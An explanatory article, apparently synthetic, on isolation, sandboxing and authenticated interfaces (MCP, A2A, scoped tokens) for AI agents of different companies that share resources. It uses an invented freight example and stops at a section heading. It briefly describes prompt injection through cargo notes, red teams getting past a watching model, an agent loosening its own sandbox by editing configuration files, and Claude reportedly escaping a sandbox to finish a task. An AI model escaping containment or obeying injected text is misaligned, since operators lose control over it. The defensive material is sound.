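# Isolation and interface standards for independently operated AI systems that share compute, data or tools

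## Independent operators, shared resources and the ways they can fail together

Isolation and interface standards for AI systems are technical and contractual rules that limit how systems run by different organisations can affect one another when they share computers, data or software. Many of the techniques come from computer security, because cloud companies already run programs on a single machine for customers who have no reason to trust each other. The newer part of the subject concerns AI systems that act on their own, often for long stretches, and that change how other such systems behave or what information they have.

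Most of this contact is unplanned. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. They found few companies that deliberately connect their AI systems to one another. Inside a company, systems that work for different people are more likely to come into contact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The sample was small (the acknowledgements name ten people), but the findings suggest that a standard written only for AI systems that exchange messages would miss much of the existing contact.

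### Terms

An *operator* is the organisation that runs an AI system and is responsible for what it does. An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. Each outcome can alter the next step, so even an operator with complete control of the agent may not control everything that influences its actions.

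A *shared resource* is compute, data or a tool that systems of more than one operator use. Compute means processors and memory, as well as language models that a provider hosts on them for many customers. Customers who share compute are called *tenants*. Data means records that several systems read or write, and tools are programs that an agent calls to perform a task, such as reserving a truck. Each type of resource carries different risks. Tenants of the same processor usually have no need to communicate, so a provider can try to close every path between them. People share records so that one party's entries will influence another's decisions, and closing that path would remove the benefit of sharing. Tools carry out an agent's decisions, and the resulting actions may be hard to undo.

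*Isolation* is technical separation that stops one system from reading, altering or starving another of resources. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a similar aim in its glossary for machines that run several operating systems at once, where each system can reach its own resources but cannot encroach on those of the others. An *interface* is the agreed channel and message format through which systems may interact. The glossary's *controlled interface* combines the two ideas. It is a boundary with mechanisms that enforce security policy and control the flow of information between connected systems. In practice, engineers isolate two systems and then open chosen paths between them, and the debate is over how many paths to open and what to check on each.

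*Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one system changes another, directly or through something they share. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea central to the study of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he argued that systems with tight coupling and complex interactions will eventually have accidents that their operators cannot follow as they unfold. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this to AI, treating two components as coupled if either sends data to the other or relies on it to work. When effects follow within seconds, as in automated share trading, a system can go from apparent normality to disaster before anyone notices. Even with more time, people can step in only if they can see the relevant state of the system, are paying attention to it, and can correct the fault.

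### Three companies and one container

Suppose a freight broker, a warehouse and a customs filer handle the same shipping container. The broker's agent finds carriers and books trucks, the warehouse's agent schedules docks and staff, and the customs filer's agent prepares import declarations. Each company runs its own agent and cannot observe the other two. The agents share a hosted language model, a store of shipment records, and a booking tool that accepts at most 1,000 calls a minute.

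The case is invented, but parts of it already exist. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company HappyRobot negotiate rates with carriers and handle bookings for freight operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport. People still do most of the work on the carriers' side.

The three agents never message one another, but they are coupled in several ways, including through the booking tool they share. The tool can handle 1,000 calls a minute, and each agent normally makes 300, so every call is served. If the broker's agent hits an error and retries until it is making 900 calls a minute, total demand rises to 1,500 and the tool has to refuse 500. If it refuses calls at random, about a third of each company's calls fail, and the warehouse gets about 200 of its 300 through although it has done nothing unusual. A fixed quota of 333 calls a minute per company would confine the shortage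 to the broker, but it would also leave capacity idle whenever the other two made few calls.

The records link the companies differently. If the broker's agent enters an arrival date of 4 March for a container due on the 14th, the warehouse's agent rosters a crew for the wrong day and the customs filer's agent submits a declaration too early. A clerk has hours to catch the mistake if those agents read the records once a night, but not if they read every change within a second.

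Looser coupling also has a drawback. Williams and Yampolskiy note that sparse connections limit how far a failure spreads but make a system less robust. For example, a warehouse that keeps its own copy of the records avoids the broker's bad edit but doesn't receive the broker's correction.

### Distance in the air and in information

Aviation is the obvious model for separation rules. Airservices Australia's *Separation standards* gives the minimum distances that the country's air traffic controllers apply. Large passenger aircraft at the same altitude en route must be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9.3 kilometres) apart. Otherwise, they must be separated vertically by 1,000 feet, or by 2,000 feet if they are flying above 29,000 feet in airspace without a special reduced minimum. Nearer to airports, the horizontal minimum falls to 3 nautical miles. In the US, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar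 Separation* also accounts for the turbulence behind large aircraft, with following distances that depend on the class of the aircraft and, for the very largest, on the leading aircraft's altitude and speed.

Instruments can measure all of these, so a controller can tell whether two aircraft comply without knowing who is aboard or why they are flying. Where there is no radar or satellite surveillance, controllers use time and estimated position, which measure the same thing less well.

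The nearest equivalent in computing is to give each system its own machine. Course notes on computer security from MIT treat this as the ideal, because a system on one physical computer clearly could not touch the state of a system on another, leaving aside physical *side channels*, which leak information through a by-product of computing instead of through a message. But the false date would still arrive if the three freight agents were in three locked buildings. A boundary that works correctly lets the message in, because it has the right format and its sender has permission to write to the records. A harmful request can arrive in the same way. "List the containers that nobody has inspected" is a reasonable query from an auditor, but the same query would be useful to a thief.

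The comparison with aviation holds for some problems but not others. A provider can set numerical limits on calls per minute, memory use and response times, much as an aviation authority does. There is no unit for measuring whether a date is true or what someone wants a list for, so rules about these need a check against something outside the message or a judgement about its purpose.

### Kinds of failure

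| Failure | What happens | In the freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Information reaches an operator that has no right to it, through a message or a side channel | The broker's agent copies a customer's confidential rate into a shipment note, where the warehouse's agent reads it |
| Starvation | One system uses so much of a shared resource that others cannot work | The broker's agent retries failed bookings until the tool refuses the customs filer's calls |
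| Harmful instructions | A language model treats text in data or tool output as an instruction (*prompt injection*) | A cargo description contains a command, and the customs filer's agent carries it out |
| Spreading errors | A fault in one system causes further faults in systems that depend on it (*cascading failure*) | A wrong arrival date produces a wrong roster, and then a truck with nobody to load it |
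| Correlated failure | The same fault appears in several systems at once because they share a cause | The hosted model misreads a date format, and all three agents make the same mistake that morning |
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses AI systems to cause harm | A smuggler gives each agent one ordinary-looking part of a job that any of the companies would refuse as a whole |

Several of these failures can occur without bad intent or broken software. Reid and colleagues trace some leakage to how developers train language models, which is mainly for conversation with a single user. The models do not reliably keep track of which party may know what. Starvation can occur even when each agent behaves sensibly. In the report's example, a team of agents shares a fixed daily credit for an outside service. Each agent draws on it whenever that helps with its task, so the credit runs out early and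 all of them stall, including those that used little. The report also cites simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models exhausted it quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Those experiments date from 2024 and their setting differs from that of a booking tool, but they are evidence against relying on agents to show restraint without being asked.

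Spreading errors and correlated failures are easy to confuse afterwards, since either can leave three companies with the same wrong date. A spreading error starts in one place and moves along a connection, so cutting the connection or checking what passes over it can stop the error. A correlated failure can happen without anything passing between the companies. The broker and the warehouse could cut every link between them and still fail together, because both depend on the same model.

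Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option test would match a third of the time. The study compared different models, and three agents on one hosted model presumably have even more in common. A warehouse that used that model to double-check the broker's dates would therefore have a rather weak check on them.

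It is harder to say how much of the trouble will come from misuse. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. Today's kind of agents were not yet in use, so the figure is better read as evidence that accidents once made up most of the record than as an estimate for today.

### Who governs what

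These problems remain even when one organisation controls every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) considered only such systems in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, and still found cascading errors, failures that agents share because they run on similar models, and agents that reinforce each other's mistakes. They concluded that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. When the operators are independent, it is harder still, because no one can see or direct the whole system.

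The 2026 report sorts deployments into three levels by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. At the first level, one organisation governs every agent. If the broker, the warehouse and the customs filer were departments of one company, one manager could set all three agents' permissions, read all their logs and shut everything down.

At the federated level, several organisations accept a shared framework while each governs its own agents. The framework's agreement layer covers obligations, conditions on how members configure their agents, liability and disputes. Its infrastructure layer provides common message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The members may write the framework together, or one party may set the terms, as an online marketplace does. The three freight companies are at this level if the booking tool's provider makes them all accept its conditions.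 Their interests are mixed, because they all want the container to move but compete for the same 1,000 calls.

In an open environment, no shared framework binds the parties. An operator may not know who is responsible for the agent it is interacting with, or even whether the other party is an agent. Distrust is the sensible default, and common standards exist only where participants choose to adopt them.

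Because the weakest bond decides the level, an operator can change level without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn about systems that a company built to deal with human customers or suppliers. If an unknown carrier uses its own agent to answer the broker's email, that exchange has moved into the open environment, whatever contract the three freight companies have signed. At the federated level, some facts, including which model each member uses, also stay hidden unless the agreement requires disclosure, so the three companies could all depend on one model without knowing it.

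The report uses a flight from Sydney to Singapore to show that shared frameworks can work across borders. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both sides follow rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The comparison is fair for institutions, but the aviation rules rely on measurable distances, so they are a stronger precedent for call limits than for checking whether a shipping date is true.

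### Three priorities

The levels show who is in a position to act, but there are three main views on what the rules should be. The first is to isolate operators' systems by default, for instance with sandboxes or virtual machines, and open a connection only for a stated reason. Its supporters would start by giving each freight company a separate quota and its own section of the records. The second is to standardise the interfaces, including the protocols that agents use to call tools and each other, on the grounds that companies share things because they need to. Its supporters would start by giving the date field a fixed format and an authenticated author. The third is to regulate the shared environment as a whole, because some failures show up only in the combined behaviour of many operators. The provider of the booking tool would then watch total traffic and slow it when it passed a limit.

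These views differ in priority, and most people who hold one would accept measures from the others. They disagree about what to do first and what to rely on when money and attention run short. Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact: whether isolation holds on shared hardware and how much it costs, whether interface rules can stop harmful content inside a permitted message, and how far errors and misuse spread between systems that are each working as designed. People also dispute whether the agent incidents of 2026 show that rules were missing or only that nobody applied the existing ones. Someone has to write the rules, too, and enforce them on companies that answer to different governments or to no particular government.

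## The case for isolation by default

The broker cannot see inside the warehouse's agent or tell whether the model behind it has recently changed. Supporters of isolation therefore argue that each operator should assume any agent it does not run may be faulty or under an attacker's control, and should limit in advance what that agent can reach.

Advocates of isolation by default argue that a connection wrongly left open is harder to notice than one wrongly left closed. If an operator starts with everything closed and forgets to open a connection, a task such as a booking fails and somebody complains. If the operator starts with everything open and forgets to close a connection, the software keeps working, and the operator may not notice the mistake until data has been stolen.

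The same caution applies to an operator's own agents. Anthropic reports that its model Claude has escaped from a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for running software, to finish a task. Its engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Instructions to a model are a weak substitute for enforced limits on what it can access. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) routinely got past defences that relied on a model's judgement, including a second model set to watch the first. The team concluded that controls must sit outside the model.

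### Separate machines inside one machine

The technical form of the idea comes from computer scientist John Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). The paper begins with an idealised system in which each user has a private computer connected only to a shared file server. Every path between the private computers passes through the server, so nobody has to trust the private computers, and the designer has to verify only the program that runs on the server.

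Rushby proposed using a *separation kernel* to imitate separate computers on a single machine where real ones would cost too much. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, processor and devices. Rushby's would give each component an environment it could not distinguish from a machine of its own, and would carry messages only along channels the designer had declared. The file server would still control who may read which file.

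A British military laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel gave each component a fixed block of memory and its own devices. With its data, it filled about 5,000 machine words, or roughly 10 kilobytes. Rushby wanted a proof method that took advantage of that simplicity.

The proof has to show that no undeclared channels exist, which is difficult when some channels are permitted. Rushby's solution was to cut the permitted channels in a model of the system and prove that nothing else connects the components. For example, the broker's and the warehouse's programs might run on one machine and be allowed to share only a shipment record. The model replaces the record with two private copies, one for each program. If the programs are then completely isolated, the record was the only channel between them.

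"Completely isolated" has an exact meaning here. Let *X* be the state of the real machine before it carries out an operation for the broker, and *Y* the state afterwards. Let *B*(*X*) be the machine as the broker's program sees it, and *W*(*X*) the machine as the warehouse's program sees it. The kernel must satisfy two conditions:

- *B*(*Y*) = *op*(*B*(*X*)), where *op* is the effect that the operation would have on a private machine
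- *W*(*Y*) = *W*(*X*)

The broker's program gets the same result as it would on its own computer, and nothing changes for the warehouse's program. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

Today's tenants need more than this. The laboratory's kernel let a component keep the processor until the component released it. Rushby treated any resulting delay as a reliability issue, not a security issue, because all the components served one purpose. Three companies with competing interests do not. The conditions also do not cover how long an operation takes, and timing can leak information through shared hardware.

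### From a process to a separate computer

Operators now approximate Rushby's private machine in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the real machine the tenants still share.

An ordinary *process* (a running program) offers the least isolation. The operating system stops one process from overwriting another's memory, but a process normally has all the permissions of the person who started it. If a clerk starts the broker's agent on her laptop, the agent can open her saved passwords and every contract on the disk.

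A *container* gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, so the agent cannot see the clerk's documents. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a flaw in it can expose every tenant. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, praises containers as packaging but does not consider them a strong boundary on their own. Default settings can weaken them further. Red Hat (2026), which sells container software, warns that Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, automatically gives each group of them a credential for the wider cluster. Most agents do not need this credential, but an attacker who took over one agent could use it to reach other parts of the cluster.

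A *virtual machine* simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. An agent that compromises this kernel still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines before it can reach another tenant. Kata Containers, an open-source project, puts a small virtual machine around each container so that operators can keep their existing tools.

A middle option is gVisor, a substitute kernel that sits between a program and the real kernel. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualisation. But Anthropic's agent deployment documentation gives gVisor and full virtualisation the same top rating, provided the operator sets them up correctly.

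With *dedicated hardware*, a tenant has the computer to itself. This removes the shared kernel and processor, but the network remains. A broker's agent on its own server, with an open internet connection and the booking tool's master password, could do the other two companies as much harm as from the clerk's laptop.

### Controls around the boundary

For this reason, supporters of isolation add controls that do not depend on the boundary around the computer. Red Hat advises operators to design each layer as if an attacker had already broken through the one above it.

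Limits on processor time, memory and disk space stop one agent from starving others on the same machine. The host has to enforce them from outside the agent's environment, so that the agent cannot change them.

File controls usually restrict the agent to a working folder. NVIDIA makes an exception for configuration files, which the agent must not edit even inside that folder. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them could loosen its own restrictions.

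An *allowlist* is a list of permitted connections or actions; all others are refused. The broker's network allowlist would have three entries: the hosted model, the records store and the booking tool. If the agent followed a command hidden in a cargo description and tried to send customers' rates to an unknown address, the connection would fail. The agent could still copy the rates into a shipment note, because the records store is on the list.

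Passwords are safest outside the agent's environment. An agent that makes bookings, for example, can send each request to a small separate program, which adds the password and forwards the request. The agent never holds the password, so it cannot disclose it. In some of NVIDIA's tests, the network restrictions held, but the agent had credentials within reach and disclosed them in its ordinary replies. Keeping the password outside does not stop the agent from misusing the access, since the program would also add the password to a request to cancel 40 bookings.

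Environments that run for months also accumulate old files, cached credentials and the remains of earlier jobs. NVIDIA suggests creating a new environment for each task, or rebuilding environments on a schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines. This removes most of what an attacker may have left behind, but not what the agent has already written to the shared records.

### Separate memory for each counterparty

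The broker also has to keep its business partners' information separate inside its own agent. A language model works from its *context*, the text it receives at each step, and many agents keep notes from one job to the next. If the broker's agent negotiates with two carriers in the same context, the model receives each carrier's offer when it writes its reply to the other. As Reid and colleagues noted, models do not reliably keep track of who may know what.

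With separate working memory, the agent opens a new context for each carrier and stores its notes on each one separately. The session with carrier A never contains carrier B's price, so A cannot extract it by questioning the agent.

The broker still needs to compare the offers. Suppose carrier A asks $2,100 and carrier B asks $1,900. A separate component could read both figures and return one word to each session, "accept" or "decline". Like Rushby's file server, this component would be the only place where the two carriers' information meets. It could be ten lines of ordinary code with no language model, so the broker could check it thoroughly. Carrier A would learn that its offer had failed, but not by how much or against whom.

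The evidence for this measure is weaker than the reasoning for it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research available up to June 2026. It suggests that dividing memory and privileges and monitoring how messages spread may be more durable than filtering text alone. But it found that research on isolation between agents was less systematic than research on attacks through user input or web content, which has relatively mature tests.

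### Scoring the broker's agent

Companies call an agent "sandboxed" when they mean anything from a virtual machine to a read-only folder. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a software developer published in 2026 as an open project, tries to make such claims comparable. It divides protection into seven layers and gives each a score for strength:

- **0, none:** nothing enforces the restriction.
- **1, cooperative:** the restriction works only if the agent's software respects it.
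- **2, software-enforced:** a separate program enforces it, and the agent cannot get round it from inside, but the operator can change it at any time.
- **3, kernel-enforced:** the operating system's kernel enforces it, and even the operator cannot relax it during the session.
- **4, structural:** the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set the control. For example, removing the network is as strong as a restriction can be, but the operator can only turn the network on or off.

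The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists strengths for common mechanisms. The table applies these strengths to two versions of the broker's agent, assuming every mechanism works as its makers describe.

| Layer | First version | Strength | Revised version | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | Small virtual machine | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
| Resource limits | Processor and memory fixed when the machine starts | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
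| Files | Separate disk, with none of the host's files visible | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
| Network | Open | 0 | Allowlist of three services, enforced outside the virtual machine | 3 |
| Credentials | Agent can see all the broker's passwords | 0 | Separate program adds passwords to requests | 4 |
| Actions | No rules | 0 | Separate program refuses to cancel confirmed bookings | 2 |
| Logging | Record of every command and tool call | 2 | Unchanged | 2 |

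The first version resembles the set-up that the taxonomy's developer considers the most common, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials. He says it gives a false sense of security. Data theft is hard only when the file, network and credential layers all hold, and the taxonomy requires a score of at least 2 on each. The first version fails because it has one 4 and two zeros, while the revised version passes.

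Neither version stops the false arrival date, because it travels over a permitted connection. The 4 for resource limits also doesn't mean that the booking tool is safe from 900 calls a minute, because the guide counts only limits that protect the host machine, not quotas on outside services.

The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that most of the taxonomy's product scores come from reading documentation rather than testing. The taxonomy also has no layer for steps taken after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. When the columnist tried to score the OpenAI test environment behind the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, he found no public information about the environment's file controls or resource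 limits.

If outsiders cannot score an environment that attracted that much attention, the broker probably cannot score the warehouse's either. This strengthens the case for isolation, because the broker can at least test the boundaries on its own side.

### Which controls come first

NVIDIA's January guidance, written for coding agents, divides its controls by urgency. Its red team considers three of them mandatory:

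- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its working folder.
- Block it from changing configuration files anywhere.

The team recommends six more measures. Operators should prevent the agent from reading files outside the folder, sandbox all the software it starts, and run the agent in a virtual machine so that it does not share the host's kernel. A person should approve every exception each time it arises. Operators should give the agent credentials only as a task requires them, and should not keep the same environment indefinitely.

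The virtual machine is optional in this guidance, which is mainly about agents on a developer's own computer, where a kernel flaw mostly endangers that developer and their employer. On a machine shared by the broker, the warehouse and the customs filer, the same flaw would expose all three, so a cloud provider has good reason to require the virtual machine.

By July, NVIDIA had changed the order. Its team had spent six months testing a range of agents, most of them connected to workplace chat, and had found agents that held individual employees' credentials and would answer any authorised user of the company's internal network. NVIDIA now put access control first, meaning limits on who may give the agent instructions. A sandbox for running commands came second, a network closed by default third, and keeping credentials out of reach fourth.

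NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested, and one of the sandboxes it names is its own product. Its evidence on network limits is still useful because it comes from the people carrying out the attacks. Where an operator had properly enforced those limits, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

A broader group reached similar conclusions in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and in its companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The companion report begins with *least privilege*, the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires and should lose them when the task changes.

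The report also assigns responsibilities to developers, deploying organisations and cloud providers. Developers of agents should tie permissions to tasks and check each tool use before it happens. Organisations that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation. Cloud providers should supply environments that restrict access to files and networks, keep each session's memory separate, and erase it when the session ends. For long-term memory, developers should check new information before the agent stores it and keep earlier versions so they can restore them.

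Some of this is already common practice. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex coding agents start with the network switched off and can edit only their working folder. Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own kernel so that a failure in one sandbox does not spread to others on the same host. Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, with support in official guidance from Singapore, China and the US, although it is not yet an enforceable rule. Much of their evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own products, so it is stronger evidence that developers agree on these measures than of how well the measures work.

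### Agents that exist to connect

The main objection is that isolation defeats the purpose of a shared agent. The broker bought its agent to book trucks, which it cannot do without access to other systems. Agents that companies offer as services to one another have even less value alone. On this view, strict isolation either ruins the product or requires so many exceptions that little isolation remains.

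Rushby described a case of the second kind, the Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Its builders based it on a kernel that let information flow only towards the more classified side. Since the Guard had to carry messages both ways, programs exempt from this rule had to do half of its job. The ban had therefore moved the connection into the part of the system that was hardest to check, and verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

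Rushby still wanted designers to separate components, but also to decide which connections exist between them. His example was an encryption device with one half facing the user's computer and the other facing the network. All user data had to pass through the encryption unit between them. The two halves also had to exchange delivery information in unencrypted form, so Rushby gave them a second channel, with a small program on it to check that the traffic looked like delivery information. The halves could communicate only through those two channels. Rushby and Randell (1983) later described this as pairing separation with *mediation*, or control over what passes through the permitted channels, and advised designers to build the two mechanisms separately.

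Jing and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents by giving every interface a contract that limits trust, authority, capability and stored state. A violation occurs only when something that crosses the interface exceeds the contract. For instance, the booking tool is allowed to send the broker's agent a confirmation number. If the agent treats other text in the reply as an order to cancel a different truck, the reply has exceeded its authority, even though the channel was permitted.

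In the freight example, there are 15 possible connections among the three agents and three shared resources. Each agent needs each resource, so nine of these must stay open. Isolation can close the other six, along with every route to the rest of the internet. This would greatly reduce what a compromised agent could reach, but the nine remaining connections carry all of the companies' business, including the false date.

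Somebody also has to list the permitted connections in advance. This is easy for the warehouse, whose agent uses the same three services every day. It is harder for the broker if its agent's job is to find new carriers and contact them directly. NVIDIA wants a person to approve each action outside the permitted set, but warns that people who constantly approve requests stop reading them. It recommends choosing the allowlist well so that such requests are rare, which works less well when an agent routinely needs new connections.

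Checking the permitted channels is harder still, because a shipment note in ordinary English lacks the rigid form that allowed Rushby's checking program to be simple. Even for delivery information, which has that form, he claimed only that the program would reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level.

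## The case for common, authenticated interfaces

The three freight companies must keep nine connections open however strictly they isolate their agents, and all of the companies' business passes through these connections. Supporters of common interfaces would focus mainly on these nine. They want every operator to use the same published message formats and the same way of proving who sent a request, so that a tool can check each request before acting on it.

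Supporters of common interfaces argue that companies will connect their agents whatever the rules are, because the connections make agents useful. Without a standard way to connect them, employees improvise. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Another quick method is an API key, a fixed code that lets any program holding it use a service. These keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one, and the same is probably true of employees.

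Improvised connections also become harder to review as more companies join. Linking every pair of 20 companies separately takes 190 links, and a security reviewer may have to understand a different design for each. With a common protocol, the reviewer has one design and 20 implementations of it. *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, an online guide, adds that custom links leak details of how each agent works. A logistics agent should be able to ask another company's agent whether a customer qualifies for fast shipping without either side exposing its model, instructions or tools. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* makes a similar case for connections between agents and tools, and points out that a shared interface still leaves permission decisions to the systems responsible for them.

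A flaw in a common design could affect all 20 companies at once. They would also share the repair, but the shared risk is a reason to keep the isolation measures in place behind the interface.

### From agent to tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how agents connect to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body responsible for MCP, dates the latest version to 28 July 2026.

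Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. Each server offers a tool or a source of data. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. The broker's host would have one client for the records store and another for the booking tool.

One of the protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only the context it needs. The booking tool would receive a container number, a date and a price limit, but not the broker's negotiations with carriers or its queries to the records store.

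This principle depends on the host, so it protects the broker only if the broker's own software applies it properly. Replies from both servers also enter the agent's context, so the agent can still pass a confidential rate from one server to the other.

An optional feature had weakened the principle further by letting a server request that the host run a prompt through the model and include context from the host's other servers. The maintainers have now deprecated the whole feature, so new software should not use it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

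The July version also requires every request to carry its own protocol version and list of supported features, which client and server used to agree on at the start of a session. A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a reference that appears openly in the later ones. These changes make it easier for an auditor to understand a single request. Servers must also label certain results, including the contents of records, as public or private. The label determines whether a shared intermediary may store a copy, which matters if the same intermediary serves both the broker and the warehouse.

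Each tool publishes a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields it accepts and the form each must take. The booking tool's might include these:

| Field | Rule | Rejects | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container number | Four letters and seven digits | A number with a digit missing | Another customer's container |
| Pickup date | Year, month and day | "Next Tuesday" | 4 March, when the container arrives on the 14th |
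| Price limit | A number above zero, in US dollars | "Reasonable" | $20,000, when the dispatcher meant $2,000 |
| Notes | Up to 200 characters of text | A ten-page contract | A sentence that a language model treats as an instruction |

Ordinary code can apply all four rules quickly and give the same answer every time. This prevents many routine errors, but none of the mistakes in the last column.

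### From agent to agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for agents that deal directly with each other. Google transferred it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after announcing it, and Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined the project. *A2A Protocol*, an online reference page, gives the current version as 1.0.0, dated 12 March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports more than 150 supporting organisations, although a company can support a standard without using it much.

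According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four things: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact. Suppose the broker's agent needs a price from a carrier it has never used. It reads the carrier's card, a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a message asking for a price from the port to the warehouse on 14 March. The carrier's agent opens a task with its own ID, which the broker's agent can track until the task is complete. The finished quotation is the artifact.

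The carrier does not have to reveal how it reached the price. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* lists among its goals letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This allows the carrier to withhold information but does not forbid it from disclosing any. If the carrier's agent carelessly mentions the lowest price it would accept, the message is still valid A2A.

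Privacy also makes it harder for the broker to get independent estimates. If it asks two carriers for a travel time, it cannot tell whether both agents run on the same model and share its errors.

### Booking one truck

The protocols carry messages, but the booking tool also has to check who sent a request and what the sender may do. Suppose at 9:00 on 13 March a dispatcher at the broker asks the broker's agent to book a truck for one container the next day, for no more than $2,000.

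The agent first uses its own identifier and cryptographic key to identify itself to an *authorisation server*, a service that issues permissions the booking tool accepts. If it used the dispatcher's password, the log could not show whether the agent or the dispatcher had made the booking. For this reason NIST recommends that every agent have its own credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

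The server must also establish whom the agent is acting for. The dispatcher signs in and approves the booking and its limits. This gives the agent *delegated authority*, which is permission to act for her within those limits. She approves the whole plan at once because she might stop reading separate requests. NIST notes that model providers are working on approved "flight plans" of this kind for agents' actions.

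The server now issues a *token*, a short digital document that the agent will present with its request:

| Entry | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The broker's authorisation server | The tool can refuse tokens from servers it does not trust |
| Agent | Broker's agent 17 | The log can distinguish the agent from the dispatcher |
| Acting for | The dispatcher, at the broker | Somebody answers for the booking |
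| Recipient | The booking tool | Every other service should refuse the token |
| Action | Book one truck for this container on 14 March, up to $2,000 | The agent cannot use it to cancel or change other bookings |
| Expiry | 9:05 | A stolen copy soon becomes useless |

Many access tokens grant less precise permissions, such as "may write bookings". They usually follow OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens where people let one service use their account on another. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows permissions as specific as the dispatcher's.

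The agent sends its request and the token to the booking tool, where ordinary code checks the issuer's signature, the recipient, the expiry time and the action. The tool can also apply its own rules, such as refusing a broker with unpaid bills. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the authorisation server determines who is asking and what permission they have, but the service receiving the token still has to validate it and enforce local policy. The tool can also require the agent to prove that it holds a private key linked to the token, so that someone who has copied only the token would fail the check.

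The tool books a truck for $1,900 and returns a confirmation number. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, MCP's July version requires the client to resend the booking as a new request. To avoid booking a second truck for the same container, the tool needs to recognise the repeat, perhaps from a reference number that the broker's agent includes in both requests.

Both companies record the time, the agent, the dispatcher, the request and the result. MCP has conventions for attaching a tracking identifier to requests, so the companies can match their logs without giving each other full access to them.

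The authorisation server then revokes the token. A tool that checks with the server will refuse the token immediately, but one that checks only the signature will accept it until 9:05, which is a good reason for the short lifetime. Revoking the token does not cancel the truck. Cancelling it would take a new request with its own permission.

The booking tool may need to contact the carrier's system to complete the job. It should not forward the broker's token, and the carrier should refuse the token if it does. NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry the original permission along a chain of services and narrow it at each handover.

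MCP does not require all of this. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that authorisation is optional in the protocol. When operators use it, the agent's software must name the intended server when requesting a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both steps, although neither is new. MCP, which Anthropic created, also depends on outside software, because a token is bound to one recipient only if the authorisation server supports this.

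### How a trusted program serves the wrong person

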